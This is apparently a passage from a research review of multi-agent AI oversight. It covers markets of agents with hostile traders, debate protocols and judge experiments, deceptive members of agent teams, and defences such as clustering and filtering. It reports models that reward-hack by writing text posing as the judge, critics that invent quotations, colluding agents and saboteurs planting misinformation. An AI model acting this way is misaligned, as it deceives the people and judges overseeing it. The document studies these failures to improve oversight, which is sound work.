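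Mixing models helped more. Across four model families of similar size, errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At 0.40, ten traders are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, did nearly as well, lowering the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. The specialised prompts in Economy of Minds may therefore provide some variety even though the agents share a model, but Qi and colleagues did not report a comparable measure.

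### Markets and debate with hostile agents

Begin and colleagues then told some of the agents to identify the correct answer and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate in which the agents read one another's arguments before answering again and the hostile agents argued for the wrong answer.

| Honest and hostile agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
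| 5 and 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
| 2 and 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

The paper also reports 67.6% for a market of ten honest traders, so the effect of the first hostile trader is unclear. Debate did better when at least half of the agents were honest, and the market did better when honest agents were heavily outnumbered, though its advantage is clear only in the last row. Guessing would score 50%, so even in that row the market's answers were not very dependable.

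The market also settled bets against the correct answer to each question, which the debate did not have. Hostile traders therefore tended to lose money and influence, whereas a debater that had repeatedly argued for wrong answers could still argue as freely as before. This probably explains much of the market's resilience. A bank could not settle bets this way on loans it refused, because it never learns whether those applicants would have repaid.

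The paper's other explanation is that overturning a confident consensus costs too much, but its formulas suggest otherwise. If the correct answer is priced at 90 cents, a hostile trader with $100 would spend $90 on the other answer and raise its price from 10 cents to about 63. The trader could reverse the consensus for a while, but would have only $10 left if the honest traders turned out to be right.

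In a further test, hostile traders skipped any bet when the price of the correct answer was above 65 cents. With eight hostile traders out of ten, this raised accuracy from 55% to 77%. Begin and colleagues say that these adversaries "self-deter", but the experimenters had programmed the rule into the system. The result shows that a market does better when attackers hold back, but the experiment did not test whether real attackers would do so.

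The study has other limits. It mostly used models with about 8 billion parameters, and none had more than 70 billion. Every question had two possible answers and came from a test of popular misconceptions. Using that test may raise the correlation, because models learn the same myths from similar text. The traders were overconfident, usually reporting 90% to 100% confidence, and they followed a fixed betting rule instead of planning their trades.

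### What an overseer can learn from the money

A market where agents pay one another keeps a record that a single network lacks. An auditor can see which agent acted at each step, what it paid and what its work sold for. In the loan example, a sudden fall in the price of checked applications would give an auditor reason to examine the checker. An agent's wealth reflects its results over a longer period. In one chip-design run, two modified copies of an agent that summarised past trials quickly lost their money and disappeared, which showed that the changes had not been useful. The prompts in Economy of Minds are in ordinary English, so an auditor can read what changed from one generation to the next. But Baum and Durdanovic described one version of the Hayek machine, another market of agents, as "incomprehensible to humans".

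But a price estimates future reward, which may differ from what users want. Qi and colleagues prove that an agent goes bankrupt if it consistently bids more than its work earns, and they call such an agent malicious. An agent can stay rich while doing harm that the reward doesn't measure. Colluding agents can also stay rich if, as a group, they take in at least as much from outside as they pay out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh argue that anyone who can improve some part of a market-based system could add a trader that profits from the improvement. An auditor might use such a trader to expose faults, but the trader would earn money only if correcting the fault increased the reward.

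Prices can also stop distinguishing between agents. When Kwee and colleagues trained a market to find its way through a small maze, all the surviving agents ended up bidding 100, the full value of the reward. Their wealth ranged from about 104 to 951, but wealth is also hard to interpret because it depends on luck and how often an agent acts, as well as on how useful the agent is.

Neither figure measures whether the agents make the same mistakes. To find out, an overseer has to record each agent's errors and calculate the effective number by independence. Begin and colleagues recommend that trading platforms monitor this number and consider requiring traders to disclose which models they use.

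In Economy of Minds, the financial record also stops when training ends. During testing, bids still determine which agent acts, but no money changes hands and no agent can go bankrupt. If the bank used the system in this form, an agent that began to make bad decisions would keep winning auctions with its bid from training.

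## Experiments on debate as a means of oversight

In one run of Economy of Minds, the verifiers stopped taking part, leaving the executor to check its own work. Debate gives one component the standing job of finding fault with another. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as the debate proposal assumes, a person or a weaker AI model could judge debates on questions they couldn't answer alone.

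### How a debate narrows a question

Irving and colleagues illustrate the idea by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 78,498 primes below a million. The judge asks her how many primes there are in each half of the range, instead of testing every number. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob, her opponent, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 steps, they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test.

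With perfect play, such debates could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Many of these problems have no known proof short enough for a judge to read. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which a fixed classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could pick whichever false digit worked best, as long as it named the digit in advance. When the liar could change its claim during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time.

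Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to accept it. They usually assign the adviser a side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer about half the time. For example, a loan officer who hears only from a model that recommends refusal is in a consultancy, and adding a second model that argues for approval makes it a debate.

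### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can win the prime-counting game only if he knows which half is wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often build arguments with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

One of their examples uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test quickly proves that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. In a slightly simplified version of the example, Alice claims that the number is prime and splits this claim into two parts: it has no prime factor below some value X, and none between X and its square root. Bob knows that one part is false, but he would have to do much of the work of factoring the number to say which. Alice can then claim that Bob's correct proof also contains a mistake that is hard to find. The judge sees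 two long arguments, and in each case the opponent insists that there is a flaw but cannot point to it.

Checking an argument's steps at random helps little. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is flawed, checking ten finds the flaw 1% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this trick, because testing whether a number is prime is much simpler than factoring it. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and found no reliable way to tell these from honest arguments. They had already fixed several other problems. For example, to stop debaters from changing what they meant by an ambiguous statement, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater that had no knowledge of the later discussion.

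*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can always win with a realistic amount of computation. But debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. A model that wrote software for the bank would have to explain why every piece of the code worked, which gives up much of the saving that made debate attractive.

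### Making fragile arguments lose

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, keeps the short debates but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe it as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
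3. Alice picks one of these claims and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until the question is simple enough for a person to judge.

If neither side can find a mistake, Bob wins. In the RSA-2048 example, Bob can give each part of Alice's claim a probability of 50% and the whole claim a probability of zero. Alice doesn't know where the factors are either, so she cannot say which of the two probabilities is too low.

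This makes some honest arguments impossible to win. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of which have to hold. Bob gives each step a probability of 99%, which is only one point too low. But Bob would give the same probabilities if exactly one step were wrong and nobody knew which, so they are consistent with the conclusion being certainly false. Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in these probabilities. An argument that needs only 51 of 100 pieces of evidence to hold is much more stable. If each piece has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has at least a 98% chance of being true, however the errors are related.

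Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to guarantee that true claims can win. Without it, an honest estimator can still defeat false claims on average, using computing power comparable to the prover's, so the rules err towards rejecting true claims. Requiring stability resembles asking for many software tests that together make a program trustworthy, even if no single test proves much. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this. It is still unclear how many important questions have stable arguments that an AI system could find.

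*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again divides the claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. Bob can then either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or choose a smaller claim to debate next.

Suppose the main claim is true if a majority of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the main claim is false, at most 49 papers meet that standard, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 do not. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a lie. If Alice had said that only 50 papers met the standard, one error could have overturned the result, and Bob might have had to check all 50 to find it. Bob would object that this second argument is too sensitive to a single error.

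If Alice defends each paper with another division of the same kind, and the debate goes three levels deep, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending on a claim the judge can recognise as false. Repeating the debate about 190 times would catch the lie 95% of the time, whereas the full argument has 970,299 (99³) claims at the lowest level.

The new rules' guarantee applies to every question, whereas prover-estimator debate could fail on a small fraction of them. Honest play is now the best strategy whatever the opponent does, while Bob's winning strategy in the earlier protocol could depend on Alice's in a complicated way. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can need fundamentally fewer questions if it uses human judgment only by asking for answers. Any further gain would require some knowledge of how people judge.

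None of these proofs shows that a model will learn to play honestly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that most theory covers which answers a judge can certify and neglects how training would produce a model that gives them. The proofs also assume that the judge gets the last, simple question right, and most experiments test this assumption.

### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the earlier experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found a similar benefit with AI debaters and weaker AI judges. The same year, a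 team led by Zachary Kenton found that the benefit was much less consistent when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

These experiments mostly did not account for what judges already believed. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge 121 factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 sessions with an adviser. The debaters and the adviser were all GPT-4o, and could cite scientific sources. Judges answered before and after each session and could ask questions during it.

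| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream | 63.4% → 56.0% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Sceptical | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |

Debate's advantage was clear overall and among the mainstream judges, but among the sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance. Much of the difference came from judges whose initial answer was correct. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

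The result depends heavily on how often the adviser is wrong. In the pooled data from the groups that Rahman and colleagues report, judges reached the right answer in about 84% of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth, and in about 37% when it argued for a falsehood. If judges continued to behave this way, an adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would produce better judgments than debate did. The case for debate is therefore strongest when nobody can assume that a lone adviser is honest.

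Carro and colleagues tested 507 people under five arrangements. They chose ten technologies that most people know little about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules), and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each. People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 chose a statement before and after reading it, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

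The comparison is less decisive than these figures suggest. The debate group started below 50%, so about half of its gain could have come from people giving up wrong beliefs and guessing. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and chance could easily explain a 9-point difference in final accuracy between groups that small. Another group answered a related question after the debate instead of the one debated. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not clearly better than guessing.

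### AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI models. The table includes the human judges and six models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
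| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. People improved the most, but five of the six models were still far more accurate than people after the debate. Those models had probably learned many of the facts in training, so the debate could raise their accuracy only a little and might lower it.

The researchers also instructed some models to begin with a true or false belief about each topic. Under these instructions, debate helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, raising Gemini's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy barely changed overall, but fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started with a false belief. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough.

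Rahman and colleagues had found better results with AI judges. Those that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after debates, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for a model without such a persona.

A judge who knows less than the debaters doesn't always benefit from debate either. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another acted as a critic that could agree or disagree, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. In the comparison, the adviser defended its own solution rather than an assigned one, which is a harder baseline to beat than an adviser that has to argue for a falsehood half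 the time.

The score in the next table averages the judge's accuracy on correct solutions and on incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the work: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
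| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested the critic's objections. In the last two pairs, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judges often just summarised what it had written. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points, so part of that gain depended on the prompt's wording. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

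Where debate helped, it did so mainly by leading judges to accept fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the benefit of a single critical statement. To check finished work, the bank might therefore need only one good critic and a judge that verifies the critic's objections.

### What the judge lacks

Experiments differ in whether the debaters have information that the judge lacks, and this explains much of the disagreement between their results. If only the debaters can read a document, each can quote the passages that the other leaves out, and almost any judge will learn something. When everyone sees the same material, a critic has to notice something the judge would have missed in order to help. Elasky and colleagues' successful critics did this, while Carro and colleagues' debates often told AI judges things they already knew.

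Prior beliefs make it harder still, because the judge has to give up one answer as well as accept another. In Carro and colleagues' study, people who were less confident at the start appeared to gain slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Irving and colleagues worried early on that if Alice opens with a falsehood the judge already believes, Bob may need to rely on facts that both debaters accept but the judge does not.

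Debaters' skill at persuasion can also lead judges towards the right answer or away from it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. Rhetorical tricks, such as needless jargon and extra length, moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The experiment included only debates in which the trick had already changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary debates.

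### Training the debaters

In most of these experiments, ordinary models followed instructions to debate, whereas Irving and colleagues proposed training models by debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this proposal on difficult mathematics problems. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge that never saw the correct answers. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution.

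The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text written as if by the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Under debate, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and the model kept most of its accuracy. At their best, the baseline model solved 72.6% of new problems and the debate model solved 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded using the correct answers. The later stability matters more than the small gain at the peak, because developers without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

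The critic also learned to manipulate the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused its opponent of misreading the problem. In that setting, letting the first debater reply made the judge more reliable, although rebuttals had added nothing in Elasky and colleagues' tests of finished answers. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They mention a separate study by Wells and colleagues in which training raised accuracy but the critic learned to mislead the judge.

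Mathematics probably suits debate better than many other subjects, because a judge can check a disputed step. A dispute over whether a loan policy is fair may never narrow to a single step that a judge can check. The training also rewarded only the final answer, so a model could win with faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right result.

### Two roles, one model, one verdict

Debate is winner-take-all on each question, since the judge accepts one answer and the other has no influence on the output. The losing side still matters because its objections can change which answer wins. But when a trained model answers without a debate, an overseer has no opposing argument to read.

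Nearly all the recent evidence comes from debates between two copies of one model. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o on both sides, Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5, and Kenton and colleagues trained a single set of parameters for both roles. These results support Drexler's recommendation to give components opposing jobs, but they provide little evidence on whether building the components separately helps.

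Giving models opposing roles seems to help in a way that adding more advisers does not. On the coding problems, Elasky and colleagues found that consulting two independent advisers instead of one used more computation but did not close the gap with debate. In preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that replacing the critic with an outside model that did not learn during training worked no better than having no critic. A critic from another supplier might share fewer of the first model's errors, but it would have to keep up with a model that was learning to beat it.

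Copies of a model can still miss the same flaw. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments erred more often by approving wrong answers than by inventing faults in correct ones. No experiment in this section planted the same fault in both debaters and then measured whether the judge found it.

Kenton and colleagues tested a mild form of misalignment by instructing the first debater to give wrong answers. Training for rewards soon overrode the instruction, and accuracy returned to about its usual level. When they also told the critic to mislead a weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them, although the first debater still learned to solve the problems. A model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one following an instruction.

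The verdict also depends on a single judge, so using several could supply some of the missing variety. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers by majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Voting did not significantly help panels of AI models, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

Discussion among AI judges improved accuracy only when the panels were varied. In panels of seven that mixed different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of seven copies of one model it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. Copies that held a correct minority view gave it up 16.5% of the time, but copies that held a wrong minority view switched to the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The members of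 the mixed panels also had different personas, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of different models from that of different personas.

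## Experiments with a weak or deceptive team member

Language models can also work as a team whose members read each other's answers. In a design called Mixture of Agents, several models answer a question, a second layer of models writes new answers after reading the first ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines the new answers into the output. Such teams have outperformed larger single models, but they are designed on the assumption that every member is trying to help. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested teams in which some members were not trying to help.

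### One deceiver in a layered team

The team had three models in the first layer, three in the second and one aggregator. It answered 500 difficult multiple-choice questions, each with four options, about long passages that were mostly stories. The aggregator could not see the passage, so it relied on the second layer's explanations. Honest members knew the right answer and argued for it without naming it. The researchers used two kinds of deceiver. A "promoter" was given a wrong answer and argued for it without knowing it was wrong. An "opposer" also argued against the right answer and could invent evidence.

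In the most severe case, each member saw a different part of the passage, and one opposer in the second layer ignored what the first layer had written. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%. The aggregator scored 37.9% with no help, so one deceptive member removed nearly 90% of the accuracy the team had added.

The damage was much smaller when all six advisers had the whole passage. The next table shows accuracy with three sizes of Llama model as the aggregator.

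| Aggregator's parameters | All honest | One promoter | One opposer | Three opposers | Six opposers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% | 23.0% | 4.4% |
| 70 billion | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% | 39.2% | 8.2% |
| 405 billion | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% | 43.0% | 8.4% |

A larger aggregator resisted deception better on this task but not on AlpacaEval, a set of general questions for which another model judges each answer against GPT-4's. An honest team with a 70-billion-parameter aggregator won 49.2% of these comparisons. When the strongest second-layer member became deceptive, the team won 37.9%, about the same as the aggregator working alone. Part of this drop came from losing a strong honest member.

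### Why position matters

Wolf and colleagues also moved three opposers around the team. Accuracy was 64.2% when the opposers filled the second layer. It was 23.2% when they filled the first, even though the aggregator then read only honest members' arguments. Those honest members knew the right answer, but they had instructions to take the first layer's responses into account and apparently passed on much of the deception. Opposers in the second layer did less harm because they read honest answers first, which made their own arguments less misleading.

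The pattern reversed when deceivers in the second layer ignored the first layer: deceivers then did more harm the closer they were to the aggregator. A deliberate attacker would have good reason to ignore honest answers, so the position just before the aggregator is probably the most dangerous. But a layer of honest members between a deceiver and the aggregator does not reliably filter out the deception.

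### Removing or outvoting the deceiver

When each member saw only part of the passage, removing a deceiver also removed the part it had read, but accuracy still rose by 15 to 45 points. The 45-point gain came in the most severe case and would bring the team back to about 89%. The missing information therefore lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, far less than the deception did.

In practice, nobody may know which member to remove. Wolf and colleagues tried four defences that do not require this knowledge, again in the most severe case.

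| Defence | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The aggregator reads all three second-layer answers | 44% |
| Cluster and prompt | Sort the three answers into two groups by similarity and tell the aggregator the grouping | 55% |
| Dropout and vote | Have the aggregator answer once for each subset of the three answers, then take a majority vote | 61% |
| Dropout and cluster | Have the aggregator answer for each subset, sort the results into two groups, and pass it only the larger group | 80% |
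| Cluster and filter | Sort the three answers into two groups and discard the smaller one | 82% |

Three answers have seven non-empty subsets, and four of them include a deceiver's answer, which probably helps explain why the vote recovered so little. On AlpacaEval, the two most successful defences restored the team's full score.

Filtering relies on bad members being a minority and giving answers that look different. If two of the three second-layer members were deceptive and argued alike, the filter would discard the honest one. It would also discard a correct answer that only one member had found. Consensus sampling shares this second drawback but has a proved limit on risk, which filtering lacks.

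### When the other members can check

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, tested a different kind of team, in which models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea. In the standard set-up, four members discussed the ranking for four rounds and then voted. When the researchers gave one member the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the results hardly changed.

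The researchers suggest that members tend to compromise, which dilutes a saboteur's influence but also an expert's. Even when one member had the official ranking and the others knew that it was the expert, the team's error was 82% higher than the expert's own on the moon task and 59% higher on the sea task. Larger teams diluted the expert's influence more.

On four of five standard benchmarks, ordinary teams scored within about two points of their best single member. On the other, they scored 10.5 points lower. The paper's headline loss of up to 41.1% is measured against an ideal team that always follows whichever member is right.

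Other experiments found that a single bad member could do great harm in an open discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), several copies of GPT-4.1 each received part of the evidence from a news article, except for one that received misinformation. After the discussion, 58.9% of the system's outputs contained the misinformation, and 19.3% of the key facts survived, compared with 46.5% in an honest group. Yet GPT-4.1 recognised every piece of misinformation when it could read the whole article.

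*When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) had groups reconstruct events from scattered evidence. Most of the group voted for the truth in 72.5% of runs when every member was honest, but in only 14.2% when a member in a key role lied, even without counting the liar's vote.

The difference probably depends on what honest members can check for themselves. The saboteur in Pappu and colleagues' experiment had no useful information that the others lacked, and its ranking was plainly bad. In the other two experiments, members needed each other's evidence and could not easily tell which parts were false. Teams seem most exposed to a liar when their members know different things, which is also when teams are most useful.

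A bad member can also stop a group from deciding. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups with some hostile members had to settle on a number that an honest member had proposed. They failed mainly by never reaching agreement, rather than by agreeing on a bad number. If the bank treated a failure to agree as an abstention, hostile members would cause delays instead of wrong decisions.

*Agent Q-Mix* (2026) trained a team to choose which of its members communicate. Replacing one of the three members with an adversary lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for ordinary debate and 10 for two other team designs. These percentages fit a test of 70 questions, so the advantage over debate may have been only four questions. The learned links may reduce a bad member's influence, somewhat as losses did for hostile traders in Begin and colleagues' market.

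### Weak and agreeable members

A team member can do harm without being deceptive. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, combined GPT-4o-mini with two weaker models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a majority vote on the members' first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion. The tests covered common sense (CommonsenseQA), academic knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

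| Team | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

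Replacing one Llama with the weaker Mistral roughly doubled the loss from discussion on all three tests. Teams with a majority of GPT-4o-mini models lost much less, and the team with one of each model gained on two tests. A weak member therefore seems most harmful when the others are not strong enough to recognise its mistakes.

Members were most likely to abandon a correct answer when nobody else agreed with it. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but this did not help.

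Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, attribute much of this behaviour to sycophancy, which in a debate means agreeing too readily instead of doing one's assigned job. They looked at debates in which the models disagreed at the start and at least one was right. On CommonsenseQA, pairs of models failed to agree on the right answer in 80% to 86% of these debates, and groups of three failed in 43% to 52%. These figures include debates that ended without agreement, so they overstate how often the models settled on a wrong answer.

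Debaters that echoed others more also gave up correct answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90 across the CommonsenseQA settings. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because another model scored the echoing by reading the same conversations in which the debaters changed their minds.

The researchers then used prompts to set each debater's level of agreeableness. The worst teams usually consisted of very agreeable debaters, and the best often mixed agreeable and stubborn ones. But the effect was modest, with accuracy on CommonsenseQA ranging from 79.0% to 82.1% across 81 combinations of prompts for a Qwen and a Llama model. The top score is probably also partly due to luck, since so many combinations were tested.

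### How members lose their independence

A bad member can change other members' votes in a discussion, whereas in a silent vote it controls only its own. Suppose four of the bank's five models each independently make the right decision on 80% of loans, and the fifth is always wrong. A silent majority vote is right 82% of the time. If reading the fifth model's arguments lowers the others' accuracy to 70%, the majority is right only 65% of the time.

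Honest members can also lose their independence by copying each other. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, model this for a group that already mostly agrees. Each time a dissenter reads a colleague who holds the most common answer, it adopts that answer with probability a. If it reads k such colleagues in each of t rounds, the chance that it still dissents is

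(1 − a)^(kt)

With a = 0.1, a dissenter that reads four colleagues in each of two rounds has a 43% chance of keeping its view. One that reads 29 colleagues in a single round has a 5% chance. In this model, reading fewer colleagues preserves more independence, but adding rounds cancels this benefit.

In one experiment, up to 30 copies of a small Qwen model solved difficult arithmetic problems. The researchers measured the variety of answers by using entropy to calculate an effective number of answers, which would be 2 if the copies split evenly between two answers. This number was about 1.8 after 30 copies debated, compared with about 6 when each copy revised its work without seeing the others' answers.

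This loss of variety hardly affected accuracy. Debate raised accuracy by 16.4 points from about 10%, and revising without debate raised it by 18.2 points, so most of the benefit came from having another try. The loss of variety mainly harms oversight, because debate removed much of the disagreement that could have warned an overseer.

Mixing three model families helped preserve variety. On the arithmetic test, it raised the upper limit on a debating team's effective number, regardless of team size, from about 1.8 to 2.9.

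### Discussion against silent voting

A fair test of discussion compares it with a vote on the same number of independent answers. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) ran this test with 23 small open models in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Three members discussing for three rounds produce nine answers, so the researchers compared discussion with a majority vote on nine independent answers. With copies of one model, discussion averaged 84.4% on four tests, voting 84.8%, and a single answer 80.4%. Discussion processed 3.4 times as much text as voting.

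They then repeated the comparison with mixed teams, using the same models in the same proportions for both methods.

| Team | Discussion | Silent vote | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, one place each | 88.4% | 89.4% | −1.0 |
| Two models, the stronger with two of three places | 83.0% | 85.7% | −2.7 |
| Two models, the weaker with two of three places | 79.8% | 81.4% | −1.6 |
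| Four models, the strongest with two of five places | 91.9% | 91.8% | 0.0 |
| Four models, the weakest with two of five places | 90.5% | 90.0% | +0.6 |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. Discussion had one significant win, by 2.8 points on MMLU, in teams of four models where the weakest filled two of the five places. A vote gives that model 40% of the weight, whereas discussion gives the stronger members a chance to correct it. But with five kinds of team and four tests, there are 20 possible comparisons, so a single significant win could easily be luck.

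These models corrected mistakes more often than they abandoned right answers (7.6% versus 4.0%). Wynn and colleagues had found the opposite, perhaps because they used older models. Ferreira and colleagues also found that discussion can look worse than it is because long conversations sometimes filled a model's context window and left it unable to answer. In one comparison, this accounted for almost all of an apparent 1.8-point deficit.

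*SLMJury* (2026) also found little advantage in discussion. When small models judged answers, the best debate was right 87.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% for both the best single judge and the best vote. Combining different models without discussion has limits too. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested a team of five similarly accurate models on estimation problems. The team had 6.6% less error than the average for teams made of five copies of each model, but it was not clearly better than five copies of the best model.

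Discussion can do better when members can test their answers. In *From Soliloquy to Agora*, Lin, Ling and colleagues (2026) had two teams turn written business problems into equations, which a standard program then solved. The teams revised their work until their results matched or they ran out of rounds. On the hardest set of problems, the GPT-4o team scored 32% alone and the DeepSeek team scored 63%. Together they scored 70%. When a judge model chose between their answers instead, the score was 52% with one judge and 59% with another. Through discussion, the teams also solved about a quarter of the problems that both had first got wrong, which would have been impossible by choosing between their original answers. Without saved records of earlier debates, their combined score was 67%.

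The program could solve the equations but could not check whether they described the problem correctly. In one example, one team assumed a customer could buy part of a can of paint, and the other assumed only whole cans. After a round of discussion, each team had adopted the other's assumption. They eventually agreed on whole cans, which was correct, but matching results alone would not have proved that.

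### Who speaks last

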